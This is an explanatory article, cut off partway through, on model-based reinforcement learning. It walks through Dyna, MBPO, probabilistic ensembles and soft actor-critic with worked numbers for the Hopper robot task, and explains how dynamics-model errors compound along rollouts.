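# Training a policy on rollouts from a learned dynamics model, and how model error compounds

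## What does it mean to train a policy inside a learned model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also uses its experience to learn a model that predicts what its actions will do, and it can then practise in that model. A robot that has hopped for ten minutes in the world can practise hopping for days in its learned model, so much of its eventual skill may come from simulated steps.

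### A hopping robot as a decision problem

Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the reference page for a standard test task in the Gymnasium software library, describes a two-dimensional robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, which has to hop to the right without falling over. The *state* is what the agent observes at one moment, which here is 11 numbers. Five give the height of the torso and the angles of the body parts, and six give velocities. The *action* is three numbers between −1 and 1, the torques at the three joints. After each step, which lasts 0.008 seconds, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The reward is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the summed squares of the torques. If the torso moves 16 millimetres in one step (2 metres per second) under torques of 0.5, −0.5 and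 1, the reward is 1 + 2 − 0.0015 = 2.9985. The episode ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Otherwise it stops after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

A *policy*, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For the hopper it would be a neural network with 11 inputs that produces three torques. The agent's aim is a policy with a high *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

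$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (0.8 seconds, for the hopper) counts for about 37% of the same reward now, and a constant reward of 3 per step gives a return of 300. Benchmark scores are usually the undiscounted sum of an episode's rewards. A hopper that stands still for eight seconds scores about 1,000. The library lists a reward threshold of 3,800, which requires an average speed of roughly 2.8 metres per second.

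All this fits a standard mathematical object, the *Markov decision process*, which is a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma, \rho_0).$$

Here 𝒮 is the set of states and 𝒜 the set of actions, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, r(s, a) is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The hopper's state therefore has to include velocities, because posture alone doesn't show whether the robot is moving up or down. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected return. This is difficult because the agent does not know p and has to act to see what happens.

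### Critic, actor and stored experience

A single reward is a poor guide to action. A violent push may earn 4 on this step and put the robot on its face ten steps later. Most current methods therefore learn a *critic*, or Q-function, which estimates the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

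One way to learn this function is to wait for the end of the episode, add up the rewards and move the estimate towards the total. A quicker way rests on a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p,\ a' \sim \pi}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action equals the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next action, so the critic can be updated from a single transition. Suppose the critic's estimate is 240 for the current state and action and 250 for the next, and the step earns a reward of 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 3 + 0.99 × 250 = 250.5, so the estimate of 240 should go up.

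This is called *bootstrapping*, which means training the critic towards a target that includes its own estimate of a later state's value. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a full observed return is an unbiased but noisy target, whereas a bootstrapped target is less noisy and available at every step but has some bias, because the estimate inside it may be wrong. An error in one state's value also spreads backwards to the values of all the states that lead to it, which becomes important once some of those states come from a model.

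An agent with four possible actions can compare their Q-values and choose the action with the largest. If each action instead consists of three continuous torques, the agent cannot compare every possible action. An *actor-critic* agent therefore learns a policy, called the actor, alongside the critic that estimates Q-values. The actor maps states to actions, and training shifts it towards actions with higher estimated Q-values. In this arrangement the actor learns only from the critic's estimates, so errors in those estimates carry over to the policy.

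Each real transition (s, a, r, s′) goes into a *replay buffer*, and training draws random batches from it, often using the same transition many times. *On-policy* methods evaluate or improve the policy that is currently acting, so their data go stale whenever the policy changes. *Off-policy* methods can reuse old transitions because they learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. The critic's target above suits off-policy learning because it depends on the current policy only through the next action a′, which the actor can supply afresh. If certain torques in a certain posture led to a fall, physics determined that outcome, whichever policy chose the torques. Off-policy methods can learn from almost any transition, including an old one, one from a human demonstrator, or one that a model generated, but Gammelli and colleagues warn that they tend to be less stable and slower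 to converge.

### Learning the dynamics

An agent with only these parts is *model-free*. It learns which actions are worth taking without learning to predict their outcomes. A *dynamics model* is a learned approximation of p, and usually of r as well, that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and reward. For the hopper, it maps 14 numbers to 12.

Fitting such a model is ordinary supervised learning, since the replay buffer already holds both the inputs and the right answers. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives a common objective, the negative log-likelihood

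$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \hat{p}_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where θ stands for the parameters of the model p̂. Minimising it means choosing the parameters under which the next states that really followed are as probable as possible. If the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, this reduces to least squares. There is some reason to expect the model to learn faster than the critic does, too. Every real step of the hopper supplies 11 state values to check a prediction against, while the critic gets one reward and a target that is partly its own guess.

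The reason to train inside a learned model is that real steps are slow to collect and can damage the robot. A million steps of 0.008 seconds take more than two hours of continuous hopping, and an untrained robot keeps falling, so someone has to pick it up or repair it. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, note both the amount of data needed and the danger of exploring on hardware. Roboticists commonly avoid these problems by training in a hand-written physics simulator, but Frauenknecht and colleagues note that a fast, accurate simulator is laborious to build and sometimes impossible, for instance when a task involves a lot of contact between surfaces. A learned model needs no such engineering and keeps improving as data arrive. Their main example is a small self-balancing unicycle robot, the Mini Wheelbot, which learned to race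 from 11 minutes of real driving and then substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans with nonlinear model predictive control. The other training steps ran in the learned model, in parallel on a computing cluster, which took a lot of computation but did not put the robot at risk.

A *real transition* comes from the environment, even if the environment is itself a program, and a *simulated transition* comes from the learned model. In many published experiments the environment is a physics program, as Hopper is, and its steps take very little compute. Researchers still count those steps as if they were scarce, because the count is meant to represent time on a machine that can break.

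### Sutton's Dyna

The scheme is older than deep learning. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, presented a family of agents under the name Dyna, which learn by trial and error, learn a model of the world and plan with it, all at once. The inner loop appears in a companion paper, Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. The agent first decides whether the next experience will be real or hypothetical. If real, it acts from its current state, observes the outcome and updates the model. If hypothetical, it picks some state, chooses an action and asks the model for the outcome instead. Everything after that is identical in the two cases: the agent adjusts its evaluation of the state towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state,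 then strengthens or weakens the tendency to take that action. (The evaluation function and the policy in this version are an early critic and actor.)

A second version, Dyna-Q, is simpler, because it keeps only a table of Q-values. For both real and simulated transitions it applies the Q-learning rule

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\, y,$$

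where y is the target, b ranges over the actions available in the next state, and the step size α sets how far each update moves the entry towards y. The model is a table too. In the basic form that Rawat sets out, it stores, for each state and action tried so far, the reward and next state that followed last time. After each real step the agent draws n pairs at random from those it has tried, looks up what followed, and applies the rule to each.

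A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a goal beyond cell 5, shows what this accomplishes. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and all Q-values start at zero. We set γ = 0.9 and α = 1, so each update replaces the old entry. Suppose the agent happens to walk straight from cell 1 to the goal. The first four moves change nothing, because the reward and the next cell's value are both zero. The fifth move earns the reward and sets the value of "right in cell 5" to 1, which is all a model-free agent of this kind learns from the trip. On the next trip it learns that cell 4 is good, on the one after that cell 3, and so on, so the value takes five trips and 25 real steps to reach cell 1.

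The Dyna-Q agent has five entries in its model and can stay where it is. Suppose it draws cells 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order:

| Value of moving right from | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the one real walk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Simulated step from cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Simulated step from cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Simulated step from cell 2 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
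| Simulated step from cell 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Random draws will seldom come in such a convenient order. Each useful draw has a one-in-five chance, so the agent needs 20 simulated steps on average, not four. It still replaces 20 further real steps with about 20 table lookups and ends with exactly the right values.

These values are right because the table is right. Suppose one entry were wrong, so that moving right from cell 2 appeared to lead straight to cell 5. Planning would then settle on 0.9 for cell 2 and 0.81 for cell 1, both too high. More planning wouldn't fix them, because the update rule uses true and false transitions in the same way. If the agent moved right from cell 2 in the real environment, the observed result would correct the entry.

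Sutton's demonstration used a maze on a grid of 6 by 9 cells, with a reward of 1 at the goal and none elsewhere. Averaged over 100 runs, agents with 10 or 100 hypothetical steps per real step found short paths much sooner than agents with none, and those with 100 were generally following the best path by their fourth trip. The paper also tested agents whose models had become outdated. In one experiment, Sutton blocked the known path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The actor-critic version of Dyna collected almost no reward afterwards, while the Dyna-Q agents found the new route after about 800 steps. In another experiment, a shortcut opened and the old path stayed usable. Only one agent found the shortcut, a Dyna-Q agent with a bonus for actions it had not tried in reality for a long time. The others' models did not include the shortcut and their old route still worked, so they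 had no reason to look for another. Sutton's 1991 overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, refers to planning with "probabilistic and ofttimes incorrect world models".

Later methods keep the outer loop but replace the tables with neural networks. The hopper makes this necessary because its states are continuous, and the robot will practically never visit the same 11 numbers twice. Sutton's table could only return outcomes that had once occurred (apart from a default for untried actions in some versions), whereas a network predicts an outcome for any state and action, including ones far from anything in its training data. Modern agents also tend to run the model for several steps in a row, feeding each predicted state back in as the next input. Such a sequence is called a *rollout*. Prediction errors can grow over the course of a rollout, which doesn't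 happen with single steps from remembered states.

### Three other uses of a model

Generating training data is only one thing to do with a dynamics model. Frauenknecht and colleagues distinguish four, and call the one described so far *Dyna-style*. The first alternative is planning at decision time. Before every real action the agent tries out candidate action sequences in the model, carries out the start of the best one, and then plans again. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives the example of PETS, which carries the model's uncertainty through the plan. A second option is to differentiate through the model. If model and policy are both smooth functions, the chain rule shows how the predicted return would change with each parameter of the policy, and the agent can climb that gradient directly. Rawat traces this idea to a 1990 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which appeared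 in the same year as Dyna and independently of it. The third, *value expansion*, uses the model only to sharpen the critic's target: H predicted rewards stand in for part of the critic's guess, and the critic estimates just the remainder,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \hat{r}_t + \gamma^H Q(\hat{s}_H, \hat{a}_H),$$

where the hats mark quantities from the model.

The hopper needs new torques 125 times a second, so a planner has to finish each search within 8 milliseconds. A Dyna-style agent does its simulated practice in the background, so acting takes only one pass through the actor. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes this advantage, and also that the learning rule for the value estimates stays the same, with only the training data enriched. That makes it easy to add a model to an existing model-free method. A planner that relies on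 a bad prediction may choose a poor action, but it plans again from the robot's true state at the next step. A Dyna-style agent trains on the bad prediction, so the effect on its critic and actor can last beyond that step.

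## How does the training loop work, step by step?

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), a Dyna-style algorithm that many later ones build on. MBPO replaces Sutton's two tables with a group of neural networks that predict outcomes and soft actor-critic, a model-free method for continuous actions. It stores real and simulated transitions in separate replay buffers.

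### The loop

Once some initial steps have put data in the real buffer, the agent repeats this cycle:

1. It takes a step in the environment, with an action sampled from the current actor, and adds the transition (s, a, r, s′) to the real buffer.
2. At regular intervals, it refits the dynamics model to the data in the real buffer.
3. It draws start states from the real buffer at random, with equal probability for each stored state.
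4. From each start state it runs the model for k steps. At every step the actor chooses an action, the model predicts a reward and a next state, and that next state becomes the next input.
5. It adds the resulting transitions to the simulated buffer and throws out old ones.
6. It draws batches that mix simulated and real transitions, and updates the critic and the actor on each batch.

Versions of the loop differ in when they generate rollouts. In Janner and colleagues' published algorithm, the agent refits the model once per epoch (1,000 real steps in their experiments) and generates new rollouts after every real step. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that generates its rollouts all at once, right after each refit.

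Step 5 removes old simulated transitions because, unlike real ones, they go out of date. Each records what an earlier model predicted for an action that an earlier actor chose, and both the model and the actor should have improved since then.

### The model is an ensemble

Neural networks tend to overfit when they have little data, as they do at the start of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) addresses this in its planner, PETS, with a probabilistic ensemble, a set of networks that each predict a mean and a variance for the next state. MBPO uses the same kind of model, and its official GitHub page, *Model-Based Policy Optimization*, describes the modelling code as a slightly modified version of the PETS code.

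Network number i takes a state and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, over the next state and reward:

$$\hat{p}_i(s', r \mid s, a) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_i(s,a),\ \Sigma_i(s,a)\big)$$

For the hopper, μ contains 12 means, one for each of the 11 state values and one for the reward. The matrix Σ is diagonal, so it contains 12 variances and no correlations between the quantities. Implementations often train the network to predict the change from s to s′ and then add that change to s. *MBRL-Lib* (Pineda, Amos and colleagues, 2021), a software library for model-based reinforcement learning, offers this as an option. The idea is that most of a robot's state barely changes in 8 milliseconds, so the network need only learn the small difference.

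Training minimises the negative log-likelihood from the previous section. For a Gaussian, after dropping constants, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_n \Big[ (\mu(s_n,a_n) - y_n)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}(s_n,a_n)\, (\mu(s_n,a_n) - y_n) + \log\det \Sigma(s_n,a_n) \Big],$$

where yₙ is the outcome that really followed. For a single quantity with error e and predicted standard deviation σ, the loss is e²/σ² + ln σ². The first term penalises errors, and does so more heavily when the network has predicted a small variance. The second term penalises large variances, because otherwise the network could make every error look harmless by predicting an enormous spread. Suppose the error is 0.02. A predicted σ of 0.02 gives a loss of about −6.8, while a σ of 0.002 gives 87.6 and a σ of 0.2 gives −3.2. The loss is lowest when the predicted spread matches the size of the errors that the network typically makes.

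The predicted variance is meant to capture *aleatoric uncertainty*, the randomness in the environment itself, which more data cannot remove. The simulated hopper has no such randomness, since the same state and action always lead to the same next state. The variances are still useful there because a deterministic environment can look random to a model fitted to thin or conflicting data, as Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) point out in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*. For example, two stored postures may be nearly identical, except that the foot touches the ground in one and just misses it in the other.

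Chua and colleagues warn that a network's own variance can take arbitrary values where the network has no data, so it is a poor guide there. The ensemble is meant to represent *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty due to lack of data. Each network starts from different random weights and gets its own dataset, which the agent creates by drawing N transitions with replacement from the N it has stored. Each network therefore trains on about 63% of the distinct transitions and sees some of them several times. (Statisticians call this bootstrapping, but it is unrelated to the critic's bootstrapped targets.) The networks end up agreeing where data are plentiful and can differ widely where data are scarce. Later algorithms measure this disagreement to decide where to trust the model, but MBPO does not.

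MBPO also holds out some data and stops training a network once its loss on that data stops falling, as Lai, Shen and colleagues describe in *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The code trains all the networks but runs rollouts only with an "elite" subset of the best ones. The original paper omits this detail, which *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls an "undocumented feature". Pineda and colleagues' library ranks the networks by their validation scores.

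At each step of a rollout, the agent picks one elite network at random and samples the next state and reward from that network's Gaussian. Averaging the networks' predictions may instead produce a state to which no network assigns a high probability. If half the networks predict that the foot grips and half that it slips, the average is a foot that half-grips. Random choice also makes it harder for the policy to exploit one network's errors. If one of five networks wrongly predicts that leaning forward adds speed, it supplies only a fifth of the predictions, and the other four contradict it. Random choice also prevents the agent from favoring networks with outlying predictions. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a test in which the networks that an optimistic agent selected most often tended to be those whose predictions were furthest from the ensemble's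 average.

In both the official code and Pineda and colleagues' library, the user has to write the function that determines when an episode ends, rather than having the model learn it. For the hopper, this function applies the benchmark's rule, so if the model predicts a torso height of 0.65 metres, the code marks the robot as fallen and stops the rollout. This gives the agent a modest amount of outside help by specifying exactly which states count as failure.

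### The agent is soft actor-critic

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe the method that MBPO uses in step 6. Soft actor-critic changes the aim of reinforcement learning slightly. The agent tries to collect reward while acting as randomly as it can:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \,\big], \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$$

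The *entropy* ℋ is high when the actor spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always does the same thing. The *temperature* α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward, and as α approaches zero, the objective approaches the usual one. The entropy bonus makes the agent explore more widely and keeps it trying several good actions when they look equally promising. Haarnoja and colleagues also cite earlier work that found such policies more robust to model errors, which is useful here because the agent trains inside a learned model.

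The critic minimises the squared gap between its estimate and a bootstrapped target y:

$$J_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big], \qquad y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{j=1,2}\bar{Q}_j(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Big)$$

Here 𝒟 is the source of the training batches. The actor again supplies a′, and the term −α log π(a′ | s′) is the entropy bonus for that action. The target uses the lower of two critics' values. This is because the actor tends to favor actions whose value a critic overestimates, and two critics are less likely to overestimate the same action. The bar over Q marks a slowly changing copy of each critic, whose weights are a moving average of the critic's past weights. Without the copy, every update to a critic would also shift that critic's target.

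In the earlier example, the reward was 3 and the target was 250.5. If the two critics now give 250 and 246, α is 0.2, and log π(a′ | s′) is −1.5, the target becomes 3 + 0.99 × (246 + 0.3), or about 246.8. Using the lower critic value reduces the target by about 4, much more than the 0.3 or so that the entropy bonus adds.

The actor minimises

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\ a \sim \pi}\big[\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q(s,a)\big],$$

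where Q is again the lower of the two critics' values. The first term favours randomness and the second favours actions with a high estimated value. Only the state comes from the batch. The actor proposes a new action for it, and because the critic is a smooth function, the agent can compute how a small change in each torque would alter the value, then adjust the actor accordingly.

A final formula tunes the temperature, so that nobody has to set it by hand for every task:

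$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[-\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - \alpha \bar{\mathcal{H}}\big]$$

The constant ℋ̄ is the target entropy. If the actor's entropy falls below ℋ̄, minimising J(α) raises α, which increases the actor's reward for randomness. If the entropy is above ℋ̄, α falls.

Soft actor-critic is off-policy, so MBPO can use it unmodified and change only the contents of 𝒟. Haarnoja and colleagues had used it without a model to teach the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk after about two hours of training on the real robot, or 160,000 steps.

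### Where rollouts start, and which actions they follow

Many earlier agents of this type started their rollouts where real episodes start, which for the hopper means standing almost upright and almost still. To practise a landing five seconds into an episode, such an agent has to predict the 625 steps before it, basing each prediction on the previous one. Janner and colleagues note that papers with this design tested their agents on shortened versions of the benchmark tasks, because errors made long rollouts unreliable.

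A branched rollout can start at the landing, because the real buffer contains one. The agent can then practise landing with a single model step, so the rollout length k no longer has to match the length of the task. Even with one-step rollouts, the agent still learns to account for long-term consequences, because the target for each transition includes the critic's estimate of the return from later steps.

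Branching also keeps the simulated data close to real data. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues point out that the real buffer determines both where the model is accurate and where the rollouts begin. The model's first prediction therefore starts from a real state, usually one in its training data, so only the action may be unfamiliar. However, the buffer holds states from every policy the agent has had, including early ones that kept falling over, and the current policy may seldom visit those states. Janner and colleagues' bound on the policy's true return includes a penalty for this mismatch.

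Branched rollouts were not entirely new. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that Sutton's Dyna amounts to branched rollouts of length one. In the reviews NeurIPS published of their paper, *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), a referee was surprised that nobody had made more use of the idea and counted the study of it among the paper's most significant contributions.

Each rollout starts from a state in the buffer, but the current actor chooses a new action. Reusing the stored action would only approximate an outcome that the buffer already contains. With a new action, the model predicts what might have happened if the robot, in the same posture, had applied the torques the actor would choose now. The critic needs this data because the actor's update relies on Q-values for those torques. If the critic has trained only on old torques, its values for new ones are extrapolations, and the actor will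 shift towards any action whose value the critic overestimates. A model-free agent corrects the overestimate by trying the action in the real environment, while an MBPO agent can correct it in simulation if the model predicts the action's effects accurately.

Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues give two reasons why simulated data speed up learning. First, simulated data shift the training data towards what the current policy does. Second, an agent that makes too many updates per real transition becomes unstable, and a model gives it many more transitions to spread those updates over.

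### One cycle in numbers

In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) reimplemented MBPO with one-step rollouts (k = 1). They trained an ensemble of seven networks, refit it every 250 real steps, and used the best five networks for rollouts. For each real step, they ran 400 model rollouts and performed 20 updates. Each batch contained 256 transitions, 95% of them simulated.

Take a hopper that has just completed the 10,000 warm-up steps in these settings, which is 80 seconds of hopping. The next cycle of 250 steps looks like this:

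| Quantity | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New real transitions | | 250 (2 seconds of hopping) |
| Real transitions stored by the end | 10,000 + 250 | 10,250 |
| New simulated transitions | 250 × 400 × 1 | 100,000 (over 13 minutes of hopping) |
| Updates | 250 × 20 | 5,000 |
| Simulated items in each batch | 0.95 × 256 | about 243 |
| Real items in each batch | 0.05 × 256 | about 13 |
| Simulated items used in all updates | 5,000 × 243.2 | 1,216,000 |
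| Real items used in all updates | 5,000 × 12.8 | 64,000 |

The agent draws 100,000 start states from about 10,000 stored ones, so it uses each stored state about ten times, usually with different torques and often with a different network. Over the cycle's updates, it uses each real transition about six times. If the simulated buffer holds only this cycle's transitions, the agent uses each of those about 12 times. An agent that made the same 5,000 updates on real data alone would use each real transition about 125 times in two seconds of hopping, which would probably cause overfitting. Janner and colleagues attribute MBPO's ability to make 20 to 40 updates per real step to its lower risk of overfitting.

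Producing a simulated transition takes little computation. The agent draws a stored posture, say with the hopper in mid-air, and the actor samples three torques. One of the five elite networks outputs 12 means and 12 variances, and the agent samples one number from each of the 12 normal distributions they define. The hand-written function checks whether the hopper has fallen, and the agent adds the transition to the simulated buffer. With longer rollouts, the agent would repeat these steps from the predicted posture, so at k = 15 the same settings would yield up to 6,000 simulated transitions per real step.

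Lai and colleagues attribute the 5% share of real data to the original MBPO, although the algorithm as Janner and colleagues printed it updates the policy on simulated data only. Lai and colleagues argue that the share should rise as the agent collects more real transitions. They derived an upper bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. One term in the bound, for the error of learning from limited data, grows with the ratio of the real share to the number of real transitions. Another, for the model's errors, shrinks as that ratio grows. The best ratio is therefore an intermediate one, and staying near it requires raising the real share as real transitions accumulate. Until then, the agent has to rely more on simulated data despite the model's errors.

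The proof covers a simpler algorithm than soft actor-critic, in deterministic environments, so it is at most suggestive for MBPO. Lai and colleagues also trained a controller to adjust MBPO's settings during training. It outperformed the original settings on every task they tried, and its schedule for the share of real data was consistent with their analysis. But the controller could also adjust the rollout length and how often the model and the policy trained, so the improvement can't all be credited to the share of real data.

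### The 2019 results and their later replication

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo: an inverted pendulum, Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and, after a referee asked about it, Humanoid. They used the full 1,000-step episodes and ran each method five times. MBPO had five competitors:

- Soft actor-critic, which MBPO uses internally, and PPO, an on-policy method, both without a model.
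- PETS, which plans with a learned ensemble and has no learned policy.
- STEVE, which uses short rollouts to improve the critic's targets.
- SLBO, which trains its policy on rollouts from the initial states.

MBPO learned faster than all of them and finished about level with the best model-free methods. On Ant, MBPO after 300,000 real steps matched soft actor-critic after 3 million. It needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time on Hopper and 40 minutes on Walker2d. However, Pineda and colleagues report that the original MBPO code removed the contact forces from the Ant robot's observations, so the model had fewer and probably easier things to predict.

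MBPO also makes many more updates per real step than soft actor-critic usually does, so Janner and colleagues tested whether the extra updates alone could explain the gain. In a "no model" control on Hopper, they ran soft actor-critic with similarly high numbers of updates, all on real data. It learned slightly faster than usual but still fell far short of MBPO. This is good evidence that the simulated data mattered, though it comes from a single task. It doesn't show which part of the design made MBPO better than the other model-based methods. The same referee who praised the branched rollouts called the competing algorithms "mixed bags of different components" and was still puzzled by the size of the gap after the paper's tests of individual parts.

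By 2024, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues had outperformed MBPO on MuJoCo tasks with an algorithm that ends rollouts where the ensemble is uncertain. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replicated MBPO's basic finding, running their version six times on each of six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the library that preceded Gymnasium. One-step rollouts were enough to match the original's learning speed. Soft actor-critic on its own, with the same networks and hyperparameters, did consistently worse.

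They also report that the original code took roughly 0.6 seconds per real step, so a Hopper run of 125,000 steps (under 17 minutes of movement) would take about 21 hours. Their faster implementation cut the time per step by a factor of about 40, which let them run the same loop on 15 tasks from a different benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite. On those tasks, the simulated data made learning worse.

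## Why do model errors grow along a rollout?

Every prediction in a rollout after the first starts from the model's own output. Suppose the model puts the hopper's torso 2 millimetres too low after one step. The second prediction starts from that wrong position and adds its own error, and the third starts from the combined error. *One-step error* is the model's error when it predicts one step ahead from a true state. *Compounding error* is the growth of prediction error along a rollout as each output becomes the model's next input.

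To measure how error grows along a rollout, a researcher needs recorded trajectories that the model has not trained on. The researcher starts the model at the first recorded state, feeds in the recorded actions, and compares each prediction with the state that followed in the recording. To measure one-step error, the researcher instead resets the model to the recorded state before every prediction. A model with very low one-step error can still make predictions far from the recorded states when it is not reset.

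### Stretched errors and unfamiliar states

Let f be the true dynamics and f̂ the model, and let s and ŝ be the true and predicted states at some point in the rollout. The error at the next step is the distance between f̂(ŝ, a) and f(s, a). Now consider a third state, f(ŝ, a), which is where the environment would go if it really were in the predicted state. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third (the triangle inequality), so

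$$\|\hat f(\hat s,a)-f(s,a)\| \;\le\; \underbrace{\|f(\hat s,a)-f(s,a)\|}_{\text{old error, after the dynamics act on it}} \;+\; \underbrace{\|\hat f(\hat s,a)-f(\hat s,a)\|}_{\text{new error}}.$$

The first term would remain even if the model were perfect from this step on. Two nearby states can lead to very different outcomes. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) gives the example of a robot that falls because of a small disturbance to its leg. For the hopper, a difference of 2 millimetres may determine whether the foot touches the ground on this step, and contact sharply changes the hopper's velocities. The dynamics can also shrink an error. A pendulum with friction ends up hanging straight down wherever it started, so an early error in its position eventually stops mattering.

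The second term is the error that the model adds at the predicted state. It can be larger than the ordinary one-step error because predicted states often don't resemble the training data. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on modelling quadrotor drones, explains that accumulated error shifts the input to each prediction away from the true trajectory. Some of the shifted states are physically impossible. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues point out in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification* that a predicted pendulum can leave the circle to which its rod confines it. No real data can exist off that circle, so the training data don't determine what the model predicts next.

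*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) gives an example from Shooter, a small video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a white bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from the previous image. One image doesn't reveal which way a bullseye in the centre is moving, so the model sometimes puts it in the wrong place, although it can predict everything else perfectly. The game would never produce the resulting image, and when the model predicts from it, more pixels go wrong. Within a few steps the targets themselves tend to disappear. This model had the lowest one-step error possible for a model of its type, but it was essentially useless for planning. Another model of the same type made the same one-step errors but gave sensible predictions from faulty images, and its rollouts remained usable.

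A better model can therefore reduce the new errors, but it can't change what the environment does to the old ones.

### A bound on the error after n steps

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this argument into a bound. It needs a number for how strongly the dynamics can stretch an error. The *Lipschitz constant* K is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states when the action is the same in both:

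$$K = \sup_{a}\ \sup_{s_1 \neq s_2} \frac{\|f(s_1,a)-f(s_2,a)\|}{\|s_1-s_2\|}$$

If K is 1.2, two states that are 1 millimetre apart will be at most 1.2 millimetres apart after the step.

In a random environment, the prediction is a probability distribution, so the bound also needs a distance between distributions. Asadi and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, it is the average distance that the sand must travel, under the most efficient plan, to turn one pile into the other:

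$$W(\mu_1,\mu_2) = \inf_{j}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s_1,s_2)\sim j}\big[\,d(s_1,s_2)\,\big]$$

Each j is a plan for moving the sand, meaning a joint distribution with marginals μ₁ and μ₂, and d is the distance between states. Suppose the environment moves an object 0.10 to the left or right with equal probability, while the model predicts 0.11 to the left or right. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01, which reflects how close the model is to being right. This closeness doesn't show up in two more common measures. Because the two distributions have no outcome in common, the total variation distance takes its maximum value of 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. When the environment and model are both deterministic, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the true and predicted states.

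Now suppose the one-step error is at most Δ for every state and action. By the triangle inequality, the error δ(n) after n steps is at most K times the previous error, plus Δ. Since δ(0) = 0, this gives

$$\delta(1)\le \Delta,\qquad \delta(2)\le \Delta + K\Delta,\qquad \delta(n)\;\le\;\Delta\,\big(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}\big).$$

Here is the bound for a one-step error of 0.01:

| K | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Growth |
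|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.050 | Levels off at Δ/(1 − K) = 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Linear |
| 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 455 | Exponential |

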